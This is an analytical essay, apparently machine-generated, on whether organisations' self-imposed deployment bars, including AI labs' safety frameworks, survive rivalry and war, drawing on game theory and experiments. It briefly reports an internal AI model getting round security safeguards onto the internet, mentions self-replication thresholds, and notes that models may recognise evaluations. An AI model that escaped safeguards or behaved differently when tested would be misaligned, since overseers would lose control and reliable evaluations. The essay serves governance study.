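# Do self-imposed deployment bars survive competitive and wartime pressure?

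## What a self-imposed deployment bar is and how to tell whether it held

A self-imposed deployment bar is an organisation's own rule against using, selling or releasing something until a stated condition is met. An army may refuse to field a weapon until its lawyers have judged it lawful. A drug company may hold back a vaccine until a trial ends, and an AI company may keep a model from the public until it has built safeguards against misuse. Such rules are easy to keep while nobody wants to break them. It is less clear how often they hold once a rival has pulled ahead or a war has begun, and why some hold and others do not.

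Recent announcements by AI companies have made this a practical question. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's own safety policy and one that no earlier OpenAI model had met. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (pretraining is the first and largest stage of building one) until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and onto the internet, and that both companies admitted the delays hurt them competitively. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according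 to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic therefore both sets the condition and decides whether it has met it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerous gap opening between what the models can do and what people can control. Governments, customers and the public see far less of the evidence than the companies' employees do, but have to decide how much to rely on the companies' promises to hold back.

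Most of those promises appear in a frontier safety framework, an AI lab's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the core of these policies as "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model can help novices make and use a biological weapon, the developer promises to add tighter security, limits on use and live monitoring. Anthropic issued the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a framework. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a deployment.

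### The parts of a bar

We can tell whether a bar held only if we know what it prohibits, what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, who can lift the bar, and whether it has an escape clause.

It is easy to confuse which activity a bar covers. Lotz described Anthropic's November step as a delay in pretraining, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company could do either without the other, so a reader who expects a release pause may see a breach where there was none.

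The trigger is the event or test result that brings the bar into force, as distinct from the condition that ends it. In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one trigger is a finding that a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and the bar ends when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both call for judgement, so it matters who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can act without them.

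An escape clause is wording that lets the holder relax the bar in named circumstances. OpenAI's applies when another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. These terms may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. An escape clause lets the holder relax the bar when pressure is greatest, but because the holder states the terms in advance, outsiders can check whether it kept to them.

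### Where promises shade into law

A self-imposed bar differs from a law or treaty in who controls it. Under a law, someone other than the party it binds writes the rule and can penalize violations. The holder of a self-imposed bar can rewrite it, and often nobody can stop them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, puts the labs' voluntary commitments in this class because the labs revise them unilaterally and no institution can compel a lab to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment.

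California law partly binds large AI developers to their own safety commitments. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they still choose what goes in. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) explains that a developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days of any material change. A lab therefore breaks the law by ignoring its own framework but not by openly weakening it.

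Mixed cases of this kind are worth studying alongside pure promises for two reasons. They show what happens to a similar commitment when an outside party (a court, regulator, buyer, insurer or treaty partner) can penalize the holder for breaking the bar. They also help in judging how a bare promise would have fared. If a government set aside a binding rule within months of a war starting, a bare promise under the same strain would probably not have done better. That inference can fail, since people sometimes keep a promise out of conviction where they would have lobbied against a law, but the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims the promise would have held.

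### Six outcomes

Asking only whether a bar held is too coarse, because bars can fail in ways that look quite different from outside. In an invented example, a company makes a spray that seals bleeding wounds. Animal tests show that the spray sometimes causes blood clots, so the company promises not to sell it until a trial of 400 patients finds dangerous clots in fewer than one in a hundred. No law requires the trial. The company's medical board reads the results, the chief executive can lift the bar, and the promise contains an exception for mass-casualty emergencies. After 150 patients have been treated, a rival starts selling a similar spray and a war breaks out.

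| Outcome | Meaning | What happens with the spray |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The bar stopped or delayed something its holder would otherwise have done | The company has stock and willing buyers, and waits eight months for the trial to finish |
| Narrowed | The bar stayed on paper while its holder loosened the terms or tests | The board cuts the trial to 150 patients, or stops counting clots that form after the first week |
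| Waived | The holder set the bar aside for one case under a stated exception | The chief executive invokes the emergency exception to supply one field hospital; everyone else still waits |
| Repealed | The holder openly withdrew the bar | The company announces that it will sell the spray without waiting for results |
| Evaded | The holder broke the bar without changing or waiving it | A sales manager ships crates to a foreign distributor as "samples" while the promise stays on the website |
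| Untested | The bar never stood between its holder and something the holder wanted | The spray turns out not to stop bleeding, so the company has nothing to sell |

Kept and untested bars are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the public sees only that a product did not go on sale. The bar was kept, rather than untested, if the company would have sold the spray had it made no promise. Finished stock, signed orders or an internal argument for going ahead all suggest that it would have. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, when they scored sixteen companies on pledges made from 2023 onwards. They recommended that companies report what they did about each pledge, partly to show whether it had changed their conduct.

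Narrowing is also hard to spot because the promise is still there, so a reader has to compare the old text with the new one. Zhu compared successive versions of AI labs' frameworks and found that, where a developer had published some account of its revisions, that account did not identify 252 of 392 material changes.

Whether an exception amounts to a waiver or a repeal depends on how widely it is used. Using the emergency exception for one field hospital is a waiver, but if the company uses it for every customer in a country at war, little of the bar is left and "repealed" is the better description. A bar's outcome can also change over time. If the company holds out for five months and then cuts the trial short, the bar was kept for five months and then narrowed. Recording only the narrowing would hide five months of real restraint, and recording only the restraint would be worse because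 it would hide the narrowing.

### Rivalry and war

An organization that holds to a self-imposed deployment bar may lose customers, revenue or a technical lead to its rivals. Leads in AI are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

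A rival's advance also weakens the reason for waiting. Once a comparable spray is on sale, holding yours back protects fewer patients. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument may well be right in a given case, but it is also the first one a holder would use if it wanted an excuse to drop the bar, so it is necessary to check whether the rival had really gone ahead and whether its safeguards were really worse.

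Competition can also strengthen responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which recruits choose an employer for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real". His own experience of hiring is some evidence for the race to the top, but his company depends on the theory being true.

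In war, the risk is defeat rather than lost market share, and the government can requisition the spray, direct the factory's output or change the law. The chief executive may then have little power to keep the bar in place. When an army or government sets the bar for itself, it also faces the enemy and decides whether the exception applies. Secrecy makes it harder to find out what happened, since the decisive papers may stay closed for decades.

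The two pressures are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. An agreement among rivals to wait together would relieve the spray company's commercial worry but would not affect a defence ministry's order. In practice, the pressures can merge. Amodei's case against stopping AI development altogether includes the claim that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, which adds a fear about state power to a commercial race.

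### What the case record leaves out

Any collection of historical cases will contain more failures than a fair sample would. A broken promise that hurt people gets an inquiry, a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation, while a committee that quietly decides to wait may leave only the minutes of its meeting.

An invented example shows how far this can distort a count. Suppose organisations set 100 bars, of which 60 are never tested, 24 hold under pressure and 16 fail. Inquiries reveal 12 of the failures, but only 4 of the bars that held leave a public trace. A historian using the public record would find that 12 of 16 bars failed, or 75%. The true failure rate among bars that faced pressure was 16 in 40, or 40%. A spokesman for the organisations could accurately say that 84 of the 100 bars were never broken, by including the 60 that were never tested.

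The AI record already has these gaps. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit only where they found public documents showing that it had done what it pledged. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A company could have scored zero because it did little, or because it had good security and sensible reasons not to describe it.

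Untested bars are common as well. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that until then its models' limitations had made them safe to deploy in the areas its framework tracked, even without safeguards. By that account, the central promise of the Preparedness Framework had not required OpenAI to hold back any model for sixteen months. That period is no evidence of whether OpenAI would keep the promise under pressure.

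Organisations also publicise restraint when it earns them credit, which creates a smaller bias in the opposite direction. Anthropic's delay, for example, is publicly known because its chief executive published an essay about it. Cases from court files probably overstate failure and those from company announcements success, so neither kind gives a trustworthy failure rate. Comparing bars that held with bars that gave way is more promising, though it can also mislead if, for example, bars with outside enforcement leave fuller records.

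Companies sometimes drop a bar because it was a mistake, not because they lost their nerve. The first version of Anthropic's RSP treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company downgraded that trigger to a prompt for further testing. It explained that it had set the threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought those abilities, at that level, called for the stricter standard. This may have been an honest correction or a convenient one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders have trouble telling adaptation from weakening when a company gives no reasons for a change. Anthropic did give reasons, but someone still has to judge whether they are good.

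Keeping a bar can also be the wrong decision. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but also mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If the wound spray would save two lives a day and the trial eventually shows that it is safe, nearly 500 people will have died because the company waited eight months. If the spray would kill more people than it saves, the wait will have prevented more deaths than it caused. When the war begins, the company has results from 150 patients and must decide without knowing which is true.

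## Why a promise to hold back is hard to keep under rivalry

The spray company benefited as soon as it promised to wait for its trial. Patients enrolled more readily, hospitals took its salesmen seriously, and the regulator saw no need to step in. By the time war breaks out, the company has already collected those benefits, and from then on keeping the promise mostly loses it sales. It may then break its word even if it is no greedier or more careless than before.

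Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best plan to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) illustrated it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* with a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build houses there announces that it will never pay for dams. Once houses exist, though, protecting them is the better choice, so people who foresee this build anyway and the government pays for the dams. Kydland and Prescott stress that this is "not due to myopia". The government considers the whole future each time it decides, but it can no longer influence people who have already built.

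Time inconsistency can weaken a bar before any pressure arrives. A rival that expects the company to start selling as soon as war breaks out has little reason to hold back its own spray.

### What makes a promise binding

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that the way to be believed was to give up the freedom to change your mind. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), he imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Going any higher would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, and the seller knows it. Even this commitment can fail, because the seller can pay the third party to cancel the bet.

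Schelling also notes that companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because without it nobody would lend to them or sign a contract with them. Where no court can enforce a promise, a party can stake its reputation on it, but only if outsiders can see both what it promised and what it did. Vague terms make this harder, because a party that wants to retreat looks for a reinterpretation under which it never broke its word. For example, OpenAI's condition that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk leaves plenty of room for reinterpretation.

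A promise that an organisation can revoke without consequence adds little to a statement of intent. Outsiders can still learn from it what the organisation currently plans, and they can compare its later conduct with the text. But under competitive or wartime pressure, the organisation has hardly any more reason to hold back than it would have had without the promise.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a government to make its word more credible. A leader ties her hands by arranging to suffer later if she backs down, for example by pledging on television to defend an ally, so that voters will punish a retreat. She sinks costs by paying now, whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. (Mobilising is not a pure case. As Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out, it also improves the chance of winning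 and so makes fighting more attractive.)

The difference matters a great deal for a deployment bar. The spray company sinks costs when it spends $10 million on the trial, and it ties its hands when it signs a contract to compensate hospitals if it sells early. The $10 million shows that the company was serious, but the money is gone whether or not it waits, so only the contract gives it a reason to wait once the war starts. Likewise, an AI lab that hires a large safety team has shown that it cares about safety, but the hiring adds no penalty for releasing early.

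*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) describes another kind of cost, which the signaller pays up front and can recover by keeping its word, such as a deposit that the company gets back when it finishes the trial. In Quek's experiments, small costs of this kind made a commitment more believable, whereas other kinds of cost worked only when they were large.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they also run a greater risk of war because they find it harder to back down. A strict enough contract could likewise force a company to hold back a spray that it now has good reason to think would save lives.

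### How rivals can restrain each other

Two rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a contract. Suppose two companies each have a spray and decide every month whether to sell it or wait. If both wait, each gets R, and if both sell, each gets P. If only one sells, it gets T (for temptation) and the other gets S. When T > R > P > S, this is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single month, each company does better by selling, whatever the other does, but both do better if both wait than if both sell.

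Repetition can change the answer. Suppose each company waits until the other sells, and from then on sells every month. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. It is lower if the company is impatient or thinks the rivalry may soon end. Then:

- Waiting forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1−δ).
- Selling now is worth T this month and P in every month after, or T + δP/(1−δ).

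Waiting is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the companies can restrain each other if δ is at least 2/4, or 0.5. If a war raises the temptation, T, to 9 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A company that breaks its promise now gains 6 once instead of 2, but still loses only 2 in every later month, so it has to care much more about the future to keep holding back. Companies with a δ of 0.6 would hold back in peacetime and sell in wartime, with no change in their values. War may also lower δ, since a government that expects to lose within the year has little use for a good reputation the year after.

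Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, prove a version of this condition for trade pacts in which the temptation varies unpredictably. The threshold then depends on the largest temptation that could arise, so a pact strong enough for ordinary competition can collapse at the first severe shock.

Slow detection raises the threshold too. If a company can sell for two months before its rival notices, it collects T twice, and δ² replaces δ in the condition. The peacetime threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 and the wartime one from 0.75 to about 0.87.

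*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI developers do not face a prisoner's dilemma, because racing towards AI that matches human abilities is often against the racer's own interest. It increases the danger and provokes opponents to race as well. If so, each side would prefer to wait as long as the other did, and the difficulty would be assuring each that the other was waiting. The heads of two labs have expressed a similar preference. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answering "I think so" in January 2026 when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These answers commit neither man to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

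### The race to the precipice

In the repeated game, a company can only wait or sell. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), developers instead choose how careful to be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Losing teams cause no harm.

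A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster at full enmity and as good as the team's own at zero enmity. In equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2, which makes skill fairly important compared with cutting corners.

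| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. A team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, so a team with a small chance of winning has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 4 and enmity at one half, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

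In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. This may not mean that AI labs should keep their progress secret, since the model's teams choose only once and cannot respond to one another's restraint.

In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop, and each can learn that the other has stopped. If the news arrives at once and the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going further, neither firm goes beyond a certain point. If the news arrives too slowly, both may race forever, which would make disaster certain. Both firms also race to disaster when each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop.

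These results are compatible because a developer may be tempted to hurry when it learns that a rival is close behind, but can stop when it learns promptly that a rival has stopped. But one lab can often check another's pause only by looking at what its models can do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

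The outcome in that model also depends on the level of risk. At low risk firms race, at intermediate risk they may either race or slow down together, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic and concludes that competitors may deploy early however large the catastrophe. One reason is that a competitor that expects its rival to deploy anyway expects to suffer the catastrophe whether or not it waits. The two papers differ largely over whether one side's restraint can lead the other to hold back.

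### "If we don't, someone else will"

Holding back can reduce the risk of a disaster even if rivals go ahead, though a company under pressure will often argue that it is pointless. Suppose five developers each plan to release a model, and each release has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer abstains, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. That is a reduction of 1.8 percentage points, nearly all of the 2% risk from its own release.

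Holding back makes little or no difference when a single release already does all the harm. If a rival has published usable instructions for making a pathogen, a second copy adds almost no risk. Similarly, if five models share a flaw that has a 2% chance of causing the same disaster whichever of them is released, the risk is 2% with four releases or five. *Racing to Ruin* describes another case, in which only the most advanced firm's technology creates danger, so a firm that is behind cannot reduce the risk by stopping unless it persuades the leader to stop too.

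A subtler version of the argument is harder to dismiss. The abstainer's customers may go to the other four developers, who then hurry to serve them. If that raised each rival's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total would return to 9.6% and abstaining would have achieved nothing. Anthropic's concern that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace is an argument of this kind. Nobody can measure a half-point change in a rival's chance of causing a disaster, so a company can use the argument with little risk of being proved wrong. A company that does so should at least have to say how much worse it expects its rivals to behave and why.

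### Escape clauses

Schelling warned that any visible loophole makes a threat less credible, and the same should hold for a promise. Rosendorff and Milner view loopholes more favorably, provided that using them carries a penalty. They study clauses that let a country temporarily suspend its trade concessions without leaving the agreement. If the penalty is too small, countries use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves nothing, but too large a penalty leads a country under severe pressure to abandon the agreement altogether.

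If the two spray companies have a δ of 0.6, losing the rival's cooperation forever costs a company 2 a month from next month on, which is worth 3 today. Selling gains it 2 in peacetime, so it waits, but 6 in wartime, so it sells and the arrangement ends for good. A clause could instead let a company sell for one month if it pays a fee, after which both go back to waiting. If wars are rare, the fee has to lie between 2 and 3, because a company would pay a lower fee even in peacetime and would leave the arrangement in wartime rather than pay a higher one. With a fee in that range, the companies sell only in wartime and the bar resumes afterwards.

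The trade record fits the idea that exits are used more when they are less burdensome. The United States opened 92 cases under its escape clause between 1975 and 1990, or about 6 a year. American firms can also seek protection by accusing foreign exporters of dumping, which usually burdens the importing country less. They filed 77 such petitions between 1994 and 1999, or about 13 a year, though the periods and legal tests differ.

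Escape clauses are more dangerous in a self-imposed bar than in a trade agreement for two reasons. First, nobody penalises the developer for using the clause unless it has arranged for someone to do so, and having to publish an explanation is a weak deterrent when a large market is at stake. Second, countries usually invoke trade escape clauses because of trouble at home, and their partners tolerate this because they may need to do the same later, whereas some AI labs' clauses apply when a rival goes ahead. If five developers all have such a clause, one defector may release the other four. That prospect could deter a developer that values the others' restraint, but not one that never intended to hold back.

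### When restraint pays

Outsiders can change how tempting it is to break a bar. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma: a large shared gain from cooperating (a high R), little harm from being the only one to cooperate (a higher S), little advantage from being the only one to defect (a low T), and a large shared loss if everyone defects (a low P). Askell et al. also think that developers often misjudge these payoffs, for example by paying too much attention to who is ahead, and that correcting such mistakes would help.

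A company gains less by breaking its bar when customers avoid reckless suppliers, courts award damages, or a good reputation helps it attract good staff. In the wartime example, a penalty of 3 would cut the temptation from 9 to 6 and the threshold from 0.75 to 0.6, just low enough for the two companies to keep waiting.

Competition does not always destroy restraint, because a company that breaks its own bar can lose customers, face lawsuits and damage its reputation. These deterrents are weaker in wartime. The most important customer may then be the government that wants the product, which can also protect the company from lawsuits, and the public may think worse of a company that holds back than of one that delivers. Customers and courts also need to be able to tell that a company broke its bar, which is difficult if it quietly changed a test.

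### What the theory predicts

If these models are roughly right, the record of wars, companies and AI labs should show several patterns.

- Bars backed by outside enforcement should survive pressure more often than bare promises. If bare promises hold up equally well, the models have exaggerated the importance of penalties.
- A sudden rise in the value of breaking a bar should be enough to end it, even when the same people are in charge and hold the same views. It would count against the theory if bars usually fell only after a change of leadership or belief.
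- Holders who have staked their reputation on a bar should tend to narrow it. Open repeal should be more common where the holder has a respectable excuse, such as a rival's release.
- Mutual restraint should last longer where each side can quickly see a breach and answer it.
- Holders should use cheap escape clauses under ordinary commercial pressure. They should use costly ones rarely, and go back to the bar afterwards.
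- Holders should say that rivals will go ahead anyway even in cases where their own release would add a good deal of risk.

The theory would be least able to explain organisations that kept a bar to their own great disadvantage, with no penalty for breaking it and no rival holding back in return. Luck or missing records could explain a few such cases. If there are many, then conscience, professional habit or stubbornness must explain much of the restraint that these models attribute to incentives.

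## Experiments and statistics on competition, war and kept standards

The ideal test of those predictions would take a few hundred organisations with deployment bars, give half of them a threatening rival and count how many bars each half kept, but nobody can run it. Researchers have instead paid people small sums in experiments that tempt them to behave badly, counted how often businesses bend a standard when they have more competitors, and compared how armies behaved in different wars. Most of this work finds that pressure weakens standards, but by very different amounts. Only one of the studies below, on the American chemical industry, looks at companies' voluntary promises.

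### Selling a mouse's life

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, ran the best-known experiment on whether markets weaken people's scruples. They offered people in Bonn a choice between ten euros and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from research and the laboratory would otherwise have killed them, so anyone who turned down the money saved one. Of the 124 people who decided on their own, 57 (46%) took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide 20 euros, knowing that the mouse would die if they reached a deal. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72%) were willing to settle for ten euros or less. The price of a mouse's life dropped steeply when more traders took part. Trading made little difference to choices about morally neutral goods, according to the abstract that Faunalytics (2015) reprinted.

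However, the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders played ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition. In Zurich, 404 students chose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some students bargained and others did not, and they played either one round or ten. The table gives the share who would give up the donation for ten francs or less.

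| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining | 42% | 75% |

Bargaining made no difference in a single round, and the gap between 69% and 75% over ten rounds could easily be chance. Repetition made a large difference, partly because the second column counts anyone who would have accepted ten francs or less in even one of the ten rounds. Among those who decided ten times without bargaining, 57 people changed their price at least once. Judged by their highest price, 24 of the 57 would have taken ten francs or less, about the same share as among people who decided only once, but judged by their lowest price, 51 would have. Judged by each person's median price, the share is 57% in both ten-round groups, so the counting method doesn't explain the whole rise.

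This matters for deployment bars because most of them are tested more than once. An AI lab with a release condition has to keep it for each new model, and again each time a rival launches something. Even if the lab became no less principled over time, a 5% chance of giving way on each occasion would mean about a 40% chance of giving way at least once in ten.

No one in either experiment was asked to make a promise first, and no one could gain more than 20 euros or francs. The students did recognise the moral problem. When Bartling and colleagues asked 62 others how most people would judge taking the money, 61 said most would call it inappropriate.

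Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested how much such results depend on the experiment's design. They had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the designs. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for ten pence per correct answer. In the competitive version, they also earned 70 pence for reporting a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated their scores.

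Competition made moral behaviour worse by a small amount, 0.086 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If moral behaviour followed a bell curve, the average competitor would be at about the 47th percentile of people who were not competing. The effect also varied between experimental designs far more than chance would explain. If the effects follow a bell curve too, with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten designs. A single experiment of this kind, such as the one with the mice, is therefore a poor guide to whether competition corrupts people in general.

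The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect, and the average estimate fell to 0.066 after an adjustment for four designs in which people dropped out unevenly. But the average could understate the pressure on deployment bars, because bad behaviour did not help anyone win in 19 of the 45 designs, whereas a company can lose its lead by keeping a bar. The researchers found no clear difference between those designs and the ones where cheating helped people win, but they had too few designs to detect a moderate difference.

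### A race between two imaginary companies

A newer experiment comes closer to AI developers' situation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with their share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

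Even in the group with a 90% maximum, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, nine from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect only about 7 each, because both would probably lose everything. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize unless a setback occurred, a 10% risk, and could expect about 99 units.

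The 338 people in the analysis chose Unsafe in 58% of their decisions from the second round onwards. The maximum risk mattered less than the researchers had predicted. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the group with a maximum risk of 60% and the group with a maximum of 90%. The figure was 64% in the group with a maximum of 10%, which the researchers added after seeing the first results. People's willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict how they played.

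An Unsafe move by the rival in the previous round did predict an Unsafe move. In the simplest analysis, it multiplied the odds by about 2.4, enough to turn an even chance into a 70% chance. Players also tended to return to Safe after a rival had played Safe. Although nobody had given them an escape clause for a rival's recklessness, they behaved somewhat as if they had one.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both sides had just played Safe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. All these patterns come from analyses the researchers devised after their original predictions failed.

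The experiment cannot show that rivalry caused the unsafe choices, because everyone had a rival. Some people may just have liked the higher payment. The bonus was at most £5. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on outsiders. Real developers can also talk to each other, inspect each other's products and lose the trust of their staff. The result about matching is still worth taking seriously because it fits the theory of repeated games.

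### When customers want the rule bent

Evidence from businesses involves larger stakes, but their competitors are not assigned at random. New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to do the testing. A garage that passes a car that pollutes too much pleases the owner, who may return for years of repairs. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 of these garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each extra competitor, up to about the sixth, increased the effect, but by less than the one before.

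Several details suggest that the garages were being lenient, not just inspecting cleaner cars. The effect was larger for cars whose results were easiest to fake, such as those built before 1996, whose test let a mechanic substitute a cleaner car. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, while those whose customers rarely switched responded less to competition. New garages were the most lenient. But Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from pass rates, and garages in crowded markets may differ from isolated ones in ways the data do not capture.

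These garages evaded the rule even though it was law and the state could penalise them, which qualifies the prediction that outside enforcement protects a standard. A penalty does little if the enforcer cannot tell an honest pass from a false one, and here the customer had no reason to complain.

Carmakers may have responded to competition in a similar way. Chopra and colleagues compared cars' emissions on the road with the legal limits and found more cheating where competition was fiercer, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. They measured competition by each manufacturer's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. Road measurements were needed because Volkswagen had fitted devices that recognised laboratory tests and changed how the car ran. An AI lab's release condition has the same weakness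 if it depends on tests that a model can recognise.

Credit ratings are a less clear case. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate them, so the agency has a reason to be generous. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, ratings rose and became less informative. Bennett and colleagues describe this change as costly to society but not explicitly illegal. It looks like narrowing, since the same grades came to stand for a looser standard.

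But Fitch did not gain business at random. If it grew fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons, competition would only appear to have raised them. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for lasting differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The ratings evidence is therefore much weaker than the evidence from garages.

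There is also evidence that competition can discourage misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* reports that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition, since unhappy customers need another supplier to switch to.

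This is compatible with the garage results, because the effect of competition depends on what customers want and what they can see. A driver wants his car to pass and knows whether it did. A buyer who wants a safe product may punish a company for selling a dangerous one, but only if the danger comes to light. AI labs have both kinds of customer. A hospital may value a lab that tests its models thoroughly, whereas a software company that needs the most capable model this month may regard the same tests as a delay. Competition should weaken a release condition more when most of a lab's revenue comes from customers like the software company.

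### Scientists who fear coming second

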